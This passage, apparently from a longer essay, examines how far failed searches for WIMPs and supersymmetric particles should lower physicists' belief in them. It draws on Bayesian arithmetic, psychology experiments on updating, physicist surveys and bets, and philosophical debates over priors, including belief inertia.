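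Unlike partner particles at a collider, WIMPs from our galaxy should be passing through the Earth all the time. Experimenters put a tank of liquid xenon deep underground and wait for a WIMP to strike a nucleus. They express the strength of the interaction as a cross section, the effective target area that a proton or neutron presents to a WIMP. In results published in 2025, the LZ experiment in South Dakota set the strictest limit of the three largest detectors, excluding cross sections above 2.2 × 10^-48 square centimetres at 90% confidence for a WIMP with a mass of 40 GeV. XENONnT in Italy and PandaX-4T in China reported limits of 1.7 × 10^-47 and 1.6 × 10^-47 square centimetres at similar masses.

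LZ had already excluded almost everything that the two weaker limits exclude, so they barely change the chance of detection. They guard against a fault in one detector, but not against the possibility that the particle interacts with xenon nuclei much less than theorists assume.

How far these experiments lower belief in WIMPs depends on the prior over two unknowns, the particle's mass and its cross section. The limit weakens for heavy particles. Astronomers know the total mass of dark matter nearby, so if each particle is ten times heavier, there are a tenth as many to strike the detector, and the smallest cross section it can exclude is about ten times larger. The table applies this rule to LZ's limit, starting from a credence of 50% in WIMPs. The upper end of each range, 10^-42 square centimetres, is roughly the smallest cross section that experiments could test around 2000.

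| Prior on the cross section (cm²) | Prior on the mass | Share excluded | Credence in WIMPs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 10^-50 to 10^-42 | 40 GeV exactly | 71% | 23% |
| Log-uniform, 10^-50 to 10^-42 | Log-uniform, 40 to 4,000 GeV | 58% | 29% |
| Log-uniform, 10^-54 to 10^-42 | Log-uniform, 40 to 4,000 GeV | 39% | 38% |
| Flat, 0 to 10^-42 | Log-uniform, 40 to 4,000 GeV | more than 99.99% | 0.005% |

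The WIMP's mass matters less than its interaction strength. Spreading the mass over a factor of 100 weakens the search's limit on the interaction strength by only a factor of ten on average. A flat prior on the cross section makes the WIMP nearly impossible, but few physicists would accept that prior, since it assumes that the particle almost certainly interacts about as strongly as possible.

Carroll tried to do this with the priors people actually held. He compared the range of WIMPs expected in papers from 20 or 25 years earlier with the limits from a couple of years before the episode. Very roughly, experiments had excluded half of that range. For the axion, a much lighter candidate that experimenters look for with tuned cavities, he estimated by eye from published plots that about 20% had been excluded. The WIMP figure predates the latest limits, but the old papers record what theorists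 expected before most of the searches.

### From the candidate to the general idea

Carroll's two shares can go into the table of versions. Suppose someone convinced by the astronomical evidence has 98% credence in dark matter, spread over WIMPs, axions and all other candidates.

| | Before the searches | Share excluded | After the searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIMPs | 45% | 50% | 31% |
| Axions | 25% | 20% | 28% |
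| Other dark matter | 28% | 0% | 39% |
| No dark matter | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The probability of dark matter as a whole falls from 98% to 97%. Axions become more probable even though searches for them have found nothing, because they lost a smaller share than average. The leading candidate is now "other", which includes the dozens or hundreds of other models theorists have proposed and those nobody has thought of yet.

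The Large Hadron Collider could also have produced dark matter particles. According to a listener, Carroll said on another episode that when the collider started, he thought it had about a 60% chance of finding a candidate, and that he lowered his expectations when it didn't. He still considered dark matter overwhelmingly likely. One reaction was that he seemed to have updated in the wrong direction, from 60% to near certainty.

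The 60% was his probability of a *find*, however, which is the credence in dark matter multiplied by the detection chance. Call the credence in dark matter q. If the collider could find a candidate only if dark matter exists, 60 points of q went to finds that never happened. What remains is q − 0.6 out of a total of 0.4, so the credence after the null result should be

(q − 0.6) / 0.4

Someone who started at 99% should end at 97.5%, which still fits the word "overwhelmingly". Someone who started at 90% should fall to 75%, and someone who started at 80% should fall to 50%. So Carroll's position is consistent only if he was already close to certain on astronomical grounds, or if astronomy has since added evidence. Both are plausible. Anyone who shared his 60% estimate for the collider but had doubts about the astronomy should lower their belief more than he did.

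He should also have moved much of his credence from some candidates to others. If he was 99% sure of dark matter and 60% sure the collider would find it, he had put three-fifths of his credence in versions the collider would have found. After the null result, almost all of that credence should move to versions the collider could not reach. Dawid and Wells mention two of these, supersymmetric particles called the wino and the higgsino, which would supply the right amount of dark matter at masses of about 2.3 and 1.1 TeV respectively.

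### The charge that nothing can count against it

Some critics, who would change the law of gravity instead of adding unseen matter, object to how supporters of dark matter respond to failed searches. When a detector finds no WIMPs, the supporters say that the particle interacts more weakly, that it is an axion, or that there is no reason to expect it to be easy to find. The critics argue that if each failure only shifts belief to the next candidate, no null result can count against the general hypothesis, so the searches don't test it.

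Carroll concedes part of this. In some models, dark matter interacts with ordinary matter only through gravity, and no detector will ever register it. If half of the "other" row consists of such models and every other version eventually failed, the person who began at 98% would still be at 88%. A more doubtful person, who began at 90% with the same proportions, would end at 56%. So laboratory searches can substantially lower a moderate belief in dark matter, but they can't eliminate it, and they can lower a confident belief only slightly.

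Dark matter can also be tested through its gravity, which it would have even if laboratories could never detect its particles. The arguments in *Dark Matters* rest on gravity alone. Computer simulations of how galaxies and clusters formed could have failed to match the real universe with five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter, and according to the post, that would have ruled out the theory. The microwave background could have shown the wrong peaks. It also implied more ordinary matter than astronomers had found, and by 2020 they had located the missing part in thin gas between galaxies.

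Versions of dark matter have also failed on astronomical evidence. If the particles had moved at close to the speed of light in the early universe, as neutrinos did, they would have formed clumps much larger than galaxies, and simulations with such "hot" dark matter do not produce galaxies like those we see. Slow, "cold" dark matter fits much better, but it also has a null result. Simulations predicted about 50 times as many dwarf galaxies around a large galaxy as astronomers could find. They also predicted that dark matter would be densely concentrated at the centres of galaxies, where the motions of stars suggest it is spread more evenly.

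These two misfits are stronger evidence for the critics than the empty xenon tanks, because they concern dark matter's gravitational effects, which every version must get right. Supporters reply that many dwarf galaxies may contain too few stars to see, or that dark matter may be "warm", moving fast enough to smooth out the smallest clumps. They also suggest that the dense centres may be an error in how simulations approximate gravity. Relying on any of these explanations lowers the odds on dark matter. If an explanation had a probability of 1/2 before the misfit appeared, relying on it halves the odds, and relying on three such independent explanations divides them by eight.

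An explanation can regain some of that lost probability by correctly predicting something else. After the dwarf-galaxy problem appeared, astronomers searched harder. As the first answer predicted, they found more very faint dwarfs around the Milky Way, with stars that move as if the galaxies contained a great deal of dark matter. The evidence from the microwave background also favors dark matter by far more than a factor of eight, so someone who believes in dark matter can accept these reductions and remain confident.

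The same reasoning applies to modified gravity. According to *Dark Matters*, it explains the rotation of galaxies well but does badly on clusters. The Bullet Cluster is hard for it to explain because most of the mass there is not where most of the visible matter is. Its supporters can also reply that only one version has failed. Some dwarf galaxies rotate as if they had no extra mass, and others as if they had more than a hundred times their visible mass. Dark matter could explain this difference because the size of the halo can vary from galaxy to galaxy, whereas a law of gravity has to apply to all of them.

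Allzén suggests a test that bears on the charge of immunity. A background assumption can reasonably guide how scientists judge a theory if they have independent reasons for it, it has a record of joining separate phenomena into a picture that observations support, and they are prepared to give it up. Dark matter meets the first two conditions well. Whether it meets the third depends on its proponents, who can show that they would give it up by stating before the next survey how many dwarf galaxies, or what pattern in the microwave background, would change their minds.

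## How people update after a fruitless search

Supporters of dark matter can say in advance what would change their minds, but they would still have to adjust their beliefs by the right amount. Psychologists have tested whether people do this in simple problems with known answers. The evidence on physicists is a handful of surveys and bets, where nobody knows how much their beliefs should have changed.

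### The desk and the bus stop

Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem to 61 students in Massachusetts, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and 25 in their last year of high school, along with a second problem that has the same structure. In the second problem, a tourist reaches a bus stop at 11:30 at night. Buses run every half hour, but only 60% of the city's routes operate this late. If this route does, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. The students were asked how likely the bus was to come at all, and how likely it was to come in the next five minutes, after 5, 15 and 25 minutes of waiting. The method of counting places works here too, with six intervals and four imaginary places for the routes that have stopped. The chance that the bus will come at all falls from 60% to 5/9 after 5 minutes, 3/7 after 15 and 1/5 after 25.

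Each student answered one question about the desk and one about the bus. One question was about the overall chance, and the other was about the chance for the next drawer or interval. Students had to answer one with numbers and the other by saying only whether the chance had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

Thirty-five of the 61 students saw that the overall chance falls, and 27 saw that the chance for the next place rises. Only 12 saw both, and no student gave the right numbers for either question. To be among the 12, a student had to be right about both the desk and the bus, so the figure leaves out anyone who understood only one of the stories. But about a fifth also saw both in an earlier trial with 42 law students in Jerusalem, which used stories about an escaped prisoner and a forgetful professor.

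Two-thirds of the answers came from holding one number fixed. In 43 of the 122 answers, students kept the overall chance at its starting value. In another 38, they kept the chance for each single drawer or interval at its starting value. For the desk, the two errors give these results:

| Empty drawers | Desk: correct | Desk: overall chance fixed | Desk: chance per drawer fixed | Next drawer: correct | Next drawer: overall chance fixed | Next drawer: chance per drawer fixed |
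|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 80% | 70% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 40% | 17% | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | 33% | 80% | 10% | 33% | 80% | 10% |

Students who fixed the overall chance in effect gave all the probability of the empty drawers to the drawers still closed, and none to places outside the desk. A physicist who gives all the probability of a failed theory to its surviving versions makes the same mistake. Students who fixed the chance per drawer subtracted ten percentage points for each empty drawer but forgot to scale up the remaining probabilities. Since the first group did not lower the overall chance at all and the second lowered it too much, the students had no common tendency to give up too late or too early.

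Their written explanations suggest where the errors came from. All of them had taken some introductory statistics, where teachers warn against the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Several applied that warning to the desk. One compared the drawers to a lottery, in which earlier losses make no difference, and another wrote that the probability was 80%, "and that's it!" Falk and colleagues think such students saw the 80% as a fixed property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a measure of what the searcher knows. Others ignored the given figures. Fourteen treated it as certain, in at least one problem, that the letter was in the desk or that the bus would come, and ten answered as if the chance were fifty-fifty.

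Teigen and Keren (2007) found a similar reluctance to update in 16 versions of an easier problem. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and runs more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. This rules out the 80% of days on which the bus comes within those ten minutes, so there is a 50% chance that he has missed it and a 50% chance that it is still to come. Most people kept the original figures and answered 10% or 90%.

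### Two locked drawers

Falk and colleagues then changed the desk so that students could see the missing 20%. The new desk has ten drawers, and the letter is certainly in one of them, but two are locked and the assistant has gone home with the keys. The arithmetic is the same as before, but 18 of 54 new students answered correctly, compared with none in the first experiment.

In a second survey, 109 students at the Hebrew University answered both questions about the redrawn desk. Seventy-three gave the right chances for the next drawer, and 48 gave the right chances for the unlocked drawers as a whole. Everyone who solved the second question had also solved the first, which is easier because only the number of remaining drawers changes.

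All 163 students in the two surveys then got the original bus problem, and none solved it. Sixty-eight of them, all in the second survey, had just correctly answered the equivalent question about the desk. Falk and colleagues suggest that the two stories don't look alike because the bus story presents the 40% as routes that have stopped running, not as extra minutes at the end of the wait. They did not test a closer match, in which the bus is sure to come by 12:20 and the tourist gives up at midnight. They report that one person, the pre-college student who thought of the ten places, solved both original problems.

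Picturing where else the thing could be therefore helps, but people don't readily do so on their own. People gave these answers on paper with nothing at stake, and someone actually standing at the stop at 11:59 might not insist that the chance is still 60%.

### Arguments from what nobody has found

Philosophers have traditionally called "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) points out that "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has much the same form and can be a good argument. The paper uses Bayes' rule to distinguish good arguments of this kind from bad ones. On this account, the argument about ghosts is weak because we doubt that our tests could detect a ghost, and because we already doubted that ghosts exist.

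Their account also explains why finding something is usually stronger evidence than failing to find it. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of being toxic, and a test detects 70% of toxic drugs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A positive result raises the probability that the drug is toxic to 93%, while a negative result raises the probability that it is safe to only 76%. So a person who finds negative evidence less convincing may be reasoning well.

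An earlier experiment by Oaksford and Hahn (2004) used dialogues on two topics, one of which was drugs. People found negative arguments less convincing than positive ones, as the account predicts. They were more convinced by 50 tests than by one, and more convinced when the listener in the dialogue already leaned towards the conclusion.

Hahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. The dialogues covered four new topics, such as privatising public transport, and participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be.

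| What varied | Mean rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the argument | positive: 4.53 | negative: 4.27 |
| Source of the evidence | reliable: 5.58 | unreliable: 3.21 |
| Listener's prior belief | stronger: 4.47 | weaker: 4.32 |

All three differences are in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but only the reliability of the source had a large effect. The prior belief moved the ratings by 0.15 points. The dialogues gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much it should have moved them. In the transport example, the negative version argued that privatisation is not beneficial, which is not quite the same as reporting a search that found nothing.

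Their second experiment is closer to a failed search. Seventy-two undergraduates judged arguments based on a library catalogue, a train timetable, a patient's hospital notes or a newspaper archive. If a timetable doesn't list Hatfield, the train almost certainly doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop, but a secret treaty may still exist even if the newspapers never mentioned it. The completeness of a record plays the same role as the chance of detection in a search. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic where "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming". This is weak evidence that he's coming if nobody has replied yet, but strong evidence if everyone else has.

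Participants' ratings varied with the kind of record, and so did the gap between their ratings of arguments from what a record contains and arguments from what it omits. Even the form of the ghost argument, which infers that a thing exists because no record denies it, averaged 3.36 out of 10, and 6.16 in the library version.

In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017) studied how people judge whether something that has never happened is impossible or just hasn't happened yet. A Bayesian reasoner should lean towards "impossible" when the absence would be surprising if the event were possible. In two experiments, people's judgements of whether an absence was a coincidence or part of a pattern were consistent with a simple Bayesian model.

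People thus seem fairly good at judging when silence is informative but bad at expressing that judgement in numbers. The desk problem supplies all the numbers and requires only the arithmetic, which Falk's students could not do. In physics, a computer can do the arithmetic, and the hard part is judging the detection chance.

### What physicists told the pollsters

Two surveys come close to showing how physicists' opinions moved during a failed search. Mättig and Stöltzner's *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* describes questionnaires that their project emailed to about 15,000 particle physicists in August 2011 and September 2012. In between, the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson but still no supersymmetric partners. One question was which theory would have the best chance of explaining any new physics that the collider found. In 2011, 23% of theorists and 24% of experimentalists chose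 supersymmetry, compared with 25% and 24% in 2012.

The question could not have measured whether the null results had an effect, because it asked people to assume that the collider would find new physics. If a physicist's credence in supersymmetry fell from 30% to 10%, and her credence in every other new theory fell by the same factor, she would give the same answer before and after.

The first questionnaire did ask for probabilities. In 2011, physicists put the chance of finding new physics at around 50% on average, about the same as for the Higgs boson, according to a summary published by CERN. Like Sean Carroll's 60% for dark matter, the figure for new physics is the credence that it exists multiplied by the chance of detecting it if it does. The second questionnaire replaced the probabilities with a scale from "fully agree" to "fully disagree", so the two sets of answers can't be compared.

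Other answers did change. In *A philosophical experiment*, a talk on the same surveys, Borrelli reports that the share answering "I don't know" to the question about new physics rose from 5% to 18% among theorists and from 11% to 23% among experimentalists. Support among theorists for theories that replace the Higgs boson with a composite particle fell from 16% to 10%. Mättig and Stöltzner suggest that support for supersymmetry held steady because the failure to find the partners was offset by the discovery that the Higgs was as light as the theory requires. The credences of Dawid and Wells's imagined pessimist, which ended only slightly below where they began, show that such a balance is possible. One theorist told the interviewers that a Higgs at 140 or 150 GeV would have ruled out his supersymmetric models, and that he would have stopped working on them.

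Even the steady 24% may hide changes of opinion, since only 10% of the physicists replied in 2011 and 6% in 2012. The replies were anonymous, so nobody can tell how many people answered in both years. If some supporters of supersymmetry lost confidence in it and ignored the second email, the results would not show this change. Doctoral students, about a third of the people on the collider's experiments, sent fewer than 5% of the replies.

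A survey taken only once is weaker evidence still. At a workshop in Madrid in 2013, 41% of poll respondents said that the collider would never find new physics beyond the Higgs. The blogger who reported this on Science 2.0 believed that 90% of his colleagues would have predicted new physics five years earlier, but admitted that he couldn't prove it. The shift would be huge if the 90% had been measured rather than recalled. According to another blog post, *Why mH= 126 GeV?*, the poll had only about 50 responses, at a meeting of theorists mostly from Western Europe.

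Dark matter surveys have the same weakness. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 people to an online questionnaire that *Physics Magazine* posted in the summer of 2025. Asked for the most likely explanation of the extra gravity in galaxies, 10% chose heavy particles such as WIMPs, 17% chose light ones such as axions, and 21% chose a mixture of explanations. Afshordi and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the failed searches reduced confidence in WIMPs, but they have no figure from before the searches to compare with.

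The only earlier figure they have would suggest that WIMPs became more popular. Chen, Halper and Afshordi (2025), in *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics*, asked a similar question at a conference in 2024, and 3 of the 70 people who gave a single answer (4%) chose WIMPs. The magazine's survey found more than double that share within a year, while detectors went on finding nothing, but the difference most likely reflects who was answering. The conference was about black holes, and 17% of those answers went to black holes left over from the early universe, compared with 5% in the magazine's survey.

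The share of people who choose WIMPs is also not the same as the average credence in WIMPs. The believer in the earlier dark matter example, whose credence in WIMPs fell from 45% to 31%, would have switched to "other" in a survey. Someone whose credence fell from 90% to 60% would have updated more but still chosen WIMPs. To measure updating, a pollster would have to ask the same people for probabilities before and after a search, and ask how likely they thought the search was to succeed.

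### Cognac and chocolate

Bets at least commit people in advance. At a meeting in Copenhagen in July 2000, physicists signed a sheet saying whether the Large Hadron Collider would find supersymmetry within ten years. The collider started late and at reduced energy, and Symmetry's *The supersymmetric bet* reports that the winning side decided it was too early to collect. They were right to wait, since a search that has barely begun has almost no chance of detecting anything. In 2011 they extended the deadline to June 2016 and let everybody change sides. Few did, according to the Niels Bohr International Academy's *Supersymmetry bet settled at NBIA workshop* (2016). Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016) reports that when the deadline passed, the 20 who had signed "yes" each owed a bottle of good cognac to the 24 who had signed "no".

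The bet was on whether supersymmetric partners would be found by a certain date, so even a firm believer in supersymmetry could bet "no" if they expected the partners to be too heavy. At roughly even stakes, betting "yes" makes sense only for someone who gives a find at least an even chance, which means that *ps*, the credence *p* times the detection chance *s*, is at least one half. After a null result, the doubt 1 − *p* becomes (1 − *p*)/(1 − *ps*), which is at least twice as large. So anyone who sincerely bet "yes" and lost should at least have doubled their doubt, unless other evidence had come in. A credence of 90% should have dropped to 80% or lower, and one of 70% to 40% or lower.

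Whether the losers did this is unclear, because nobody recorded how confident they were. The Nobel laureate David Gross, who had lost a separate bet on supersymmetry, said at the settlement that he would go on believing in it, though apparently not in its simplest form. That is consistent with the rule if he began close to certain, since doubling the doubt of someone who is 99% confident leaves them 98% confident.

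Symmetry's *Winners declared in SUSY bet* reports that Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theorist who had signed "yes", gave two reasons. The collider had gathered only 1% of its planned data, and it had ruled out only the plainest form of the theory, while he favoured split supersymmetry. The second reason is fair, because theorists had proposed split supersymmetry years before he joined the bet, so nobody invented it to explain the failure. The first is weaker than it sounds. If the smallest detectable signal is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, as in Fowlie's simulations, 1% of the data already reveals any signal more than ten times as strong as the weakest one the full data could reveal. Neither reason cancels the update that his "yes" implies, if he meant it. He may not have, since he normally refuses to bet on physics and says he signed because the mood in the restaurant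 was so jovial.

In 2009 Frank Wilczek, another Nobel laureate, bet the physicist Garrett Lisi $1,000 that the collider would find a supersymmetric particle by July 2015. They extended the bet by a year, and Wilczek conceded in August 2016, according to Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016). He also bet the Swedish physicist Tord Ekelöf 100 chocolate Nobel medals that such a particle would turn up by 2019. Before that deadline he told Gizmodo that much of the searching the collider would do by then was already done, and that the window was "closing pretty rapidly, I'm afraid". His hope of winning fell, as the rule predicts when a search is running out of places to look, but that doesn't tell us how far his belief in supersymmetry itself had fallen.

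## What a null result shows when the prior is contested

Nobody can check whether the physicists who lost bets on supersymmetry updated correctly, because they never said how they had spread their credence over the possible masses. But stating their priors would not have ended the argument. In the earlier example, a particle may have any mass from 10 to 10,000 GeV, and a search that would have found it below 1,000 GeV finds nothing. A 50% credence that the particle exists then falls to 47% on a flat prior, 25% on a log-uniform prior and 0.9% on a prior proportional to 1/m². Physicists who hold these different priors can agree about the detector, the data and Bayes' rule and still disagree about how likely the particle is to exist, and repeating the search will not settle the disagreement.

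### A Bayes factor for every mass

One response is to leave averaging over the prior to the reader. Fowlie (2024), in *The Bayes factor surface for searches for new physics*, proposes that experimenters publish a Bayes factor for each possible value of the parameter, such as a particle's mass, instead of one overall figure. Each factor compares a particle of exactly that mass with no particle at all, so no prior over masses is needed. Experimenters still have to average over quantities such as the amount of background noise, but side measurements usually constrain these well enough to avoid controversy.

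If the search has a 90% chance of detecting a particle lighter than 1,000 GeV and no chance of detecting a heavier one, the Bayes factor is 0.1 at every mass below 1,000 GeV and 1 at every mass above it. Readers average these values over their own prior on the mass and multiply their odds that the particle exists by that average. With the log-uniform prior the average is 0.4, so a 50% belief falls to 29%, as before. Readers can combine several experiments by multiplying their Bayes factors at each mass, provided the experiments are independent and share no uncertain background quantities.

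Unless experimenters add a correction to ordinary exclusion limits, a search that cannot detect a 5,000 GeV particle will still exclude it at 95% confidence about one time in twenty, because the noise fluctuates downward. This method avoids the problem because the Bayes factor at that mass is always exactly 1. Fowlie shows that, on average, a real particle's mass has a Bayes factor below 1/10 at most 10% of the time, so the chart also limits false exclusions.

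The chart cannot give the total, however. If there are no limits on the parameter prior, the average can be anything between the lowest and highest values on the chart, which here are 0.1 and 1, so a credence of 50% could end up anywhere from 9% to 50%. If the search never misses a particle below 1,000 GeV, the lowest value is zero, and the credence could end up between 0 and 50%. As Cousins points out, when a hypothesis has an unknown parameter, the Bayes factor also depends on personal judgement, although people often think such judgement enters Bayes' rule only through the prior odds.

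A chart is also hard to read with more than two parameters. The version of supersymmetry that CMS fitted has 19, and averaging over 17 of them to chart the other two makes the chart depend on the prior again.

### Averaging over priors

A physicist who cannot choose between the log-uniform prior and the 1/m² prior could give each a weight of one half. If the particle exists, the probability of the null result is 0.333 on the first prior and 0.009 on the second, so the average is 0.171. The physicist's credence that the particle exists falls from 50% to 0.171/1.171, or about 15%.

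The null result also changes the weights of the two priors. It was 37 times as probable under the log-uniform prior as under the other, so the log-uniform prior now holds 97% of the surviving probability. From then on, the physicist will update almost as if they had held only that prior. A second search that excludes masses up to 3,162 GeV would multiply the odds that the particle exists by 0.5 under the log-uniform prior and by 0.49 under the mixture.

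The table shows how much the weights matter.

| Weight on flat, log-uniform and 1/m² priors | Credence after the null result | Prior with most of the surviving probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 15% | Log-uniform (97%) |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 29% | Flat (72%) |
| 0, 1/10, 9/10 | 4% | Log-uniform (80%) |
| 1/10, 0, 9/10 | 9% | Flat (92%) |

Even a small weight on a prior that leaves room for heavy particles keeps the credence from falling very far, much as a small doubt about Flight 447's beacons did. Mixing priors this way protects a physicist from being overconfident in a single prior, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement, because a mixture is another prior and someone has to choose the weights. If one physicist gives the log-uniform prior a weight of 10% and another gives it 90%, with the rest on the 1/m² prior, their credences end up at 4% and 23%. Those are only slightly closer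 together than the 0.9% and 25% they would have reached with one prior each.

### Credences that are ranges

Perhaps the physicist should not choose a single prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses the example of what credence someone should have that the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 seems right, it is hard to explain why 0.75001 would be wrong. Some philosophers conclude that thin evidence justifies only a set of credences.

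Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, examines a version of imprecise Bayesianism that the philosopher James Joyce defends. On Joyce's view, a person's state of belief is the set of probability functions compatible with their evidence. When new evidence arrives, the person updates every function in the set by Bayes' rule. A claim about their confidence is definitely true only if it is true of every function in the set. Someone who draws a marble from an urn with 50 black and 50 white marbles should have a credence of exactly 0.5 that it is black. If they know only that the marbles are black or white, their credence should be a range.

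A physicist whose set of priors includes the flat, log-uniform and 1/m² priors ends up with a credence between 0.9% and 47%. They can say definitely that the credence has fallen, but not whether it has fallen a little or a lot.

#### Belief inertia

The bigger problem is that evidence never narrows the range of credences if the set of priors is wide enough. In Joyce's example, someone is about to toss a coin of unknown bias. With no evidence about the bias, they must include every prior over it, so their credence in heads covers everything between 0 and 1. If the coin then lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, the next toss seems to have about a 50% chance of landing heads, but the set still contains priors that those tosses barely change. One is a beta distribution, the family that astronomers used for the share of planets with life, with α = 80,300 and β = 19,700. It works as if the person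 had already seen 100,000 tosses, 80.3% of them heads, and after the real tosses it still gives heads a probability of 80%. For any value between 0 and 1, some prior in the set gives heads that probability after the tosses, so the range stays the same. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

Suppose a physicist has a credence of exactly 50% in a particle but allows every possible prior over its parameters. The first null result turns the 50% into a range from 0 to 50%, and later null results do not change that range as long as some masses remain out of reach. If the physicist also allows every prior credence between 0 and 1, even the first null result leaves the range unchanged. With a detection chance of 99%, for example, a null result lowers a credence of 99.99% to 99%, but it also lowers a credence of 99.9999% to 99.99%, which takes the place of the first.

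Joyce accepts this result. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how the tosses should change their opinion. Vallinder replies that the problem extends beyond odd cases like the coin. On Joyce's principle, people with no evidence must begin with the widest possible range for every claim that could be true or false, and most of these ranges would never narrow. A conventional Bayesian is allowed to hold a stubborn prior, which would still eventually approach the truth, but Joyce's view requires everyone to include all the stubborn priors, and the set as a whole never approaches it.

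#### Attempts to cure it

Joyce mentions two limits that might help but does not endorse them. Each prior would have to give some probability to every interval of biases and start with a credence in heads within set bounds, such as 10% to 90%. Vallinder proves that these limits are not enough. The stubborn prior above satisfies both, and a similar one exists for every value between the bounds.

A set of beta priors will learn if the sum of α and β is capped. With a cap of 10, no prior can count for more than ten imaginary tosses, and after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses the range runs only from 49.5% to 50.5%. Vallinder suggests that a set would also learn if α and β differed by at most a fixed factor in every prior, but a factor of five would still admit the stubborn prior, whose α is only about four times its β. In the particle search, the physicist could require every prior to put at least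 20% of its probability on the masses searched, so that a null result lowers 50% to 44% or less.

These limits work, but no evidence supports setting the cap at 10 or the minimum at 20%. Joyce adopted sets of credences to avoid going beyond the evidence in this way. Vallinder concludes that the choice of set must be largely subjective, which removes much of the advantage of using a set instead of a single prior.

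Other philosophers are more optimistic. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, places constraints on the set as a whole rather than on each member. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise credences. Another option is to change the updating rule. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* shows that Henry Kyburg's system, which uses the standard rule only in special cases, avoids inertia very broadly.

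Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, also points out that if someone's credences are inert, their final beliefs can depend on whether they heard of a new hypothesis before or after seeing the evidence. This would be awkward in physics, where theorists often propose a new version of an idea after a search has failed.

### Narrowing the choice of priors

Physicists could instead try to agree on which priors are reasonable, and physics supplies some limits. Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, notes that a mass can't exceed the Planck scale, which rules out infinite ranges. But a log-uniform prior for the particle's mass could still end anywhere from 10,000 GeV to the Planck scale, and the credence after the null result would then range from 25% to 47%.

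Knowing what a parameter represents can narrow the choice of prior further. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, compares two laws for a falling object, one with constant acceleration and one with an extra term that makes the acceleration change steadily over time. Four measurements favour the constant-acceleration law by about 120 to 1 if the prior for the extra term has a width of 50 metres per second cubed, but they favour neither law if the width is far below 1. Physicists already know that the term must be tiny if it represents a slow change in the strength of gravity, but it could be large if the object is a fluttering sheet of paper.

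Another useful question is how strange a prior would have to be to overturn a result. Fowlie asks this about two simplified theories of the Z boson's mass, which is about 100 GeV. In the first, the mass equals an unknown parameter. In the second, the parameter has to cancel an effect at the Planck scale almost exactly, leaving 100 GeV. If the parameter has the same log-uniform prior in both theories, the measured mass favours the first by about 10^32 to 1.

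One could make the theories equal by spreading the first theory's prior over 10^32 times as many orders of magnitude as the second's, or by squeezing the second theory's prior into an extremely narrow range around the value it needs. A prior that rises steeply towards high values in both theories would also work, but only because both would then predict a Z boson near the Planck scale. These choices seem contrived, so the conclusion does not depend much on the prior.

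The particle search does not pass this test so easily. A physicist's credence of 50% stays above 40% only if they put more than two-thirds of the parameter prior above 1,000 GeV, and it falls below 5% only if they put less than about 5% there. A reasonable person could have held either prior.

#### Formal rules

A formal rule would remove the choice of prior. Harold Jeffreys's best-known rule gives most weight to parameter values where a small change in the parameter greatly changes the probable results of the experiment. The rule gives the same answer however the parameter is expressed, for example as the mass or its square.

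But Jeffreys's rule derives the prior from the experiment. If a search's sensitivity falls smoothly from 100% for the lightest possible particle to zero for the heaviest, the rule always makes the average sensitivity, and so the detection chance s, exactly 0.5. Oddly, a null result then lowers a 50% belief that the particle exists to 33%, whether the search could detect particles up to about 100 GeV or up to about 5,000 GeV. Jeffreys intended this rule for estimating a parameter, and he used other priors to test whether an effect exists.

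Bayesian statisticians disagree about what rule to use for such tests. Cousins reports that Dennis Lindley praised Jeffreys for giving the null hypothesis its own share of prior probability, but considered his estimation rule a mistake because it depends on data the experiment could have produced but did not. José Bernardo objects to giving the null hypothesis its own share, and proposes a different formal rule for both estimation and testing. For his own prior on the rate of proton decay, Cousins guesses a scale of perhaps 10^-28 and calls the choice rather arbitrary.

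Dawid and Wells try to limit the prior credence p instead, by considering how often scientific theories succeed. They suggest a credence of 1% to 3% for a theory that fits the existing data but has no support of its own. Two of their imaginary physicists start at 2.5%, expecting one in forty such theories to succeed. Dawid and Wells also argue that, to be consistent, anyone who counts the failure to find partner particles against supersymmetry should count the light Higgs boson in its favour. These limits are sensible, although the one in forty is a judgement and not a count of real theories. But they don't settle the parameter prior, which is all that the physicists in the mass example disagree about.

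### Reporting only what was tested

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo would do without credences. In *10 years after the July 4 statistical discovery of the Higgs* (2022), a post on her blog Error Statistics, she defends the standard tests that particle physicists use. On her account, data support a claim if it has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. Null results set upper bounds on how far nature can depart from the Standard Model, and they stop physicists from following wrong paths.

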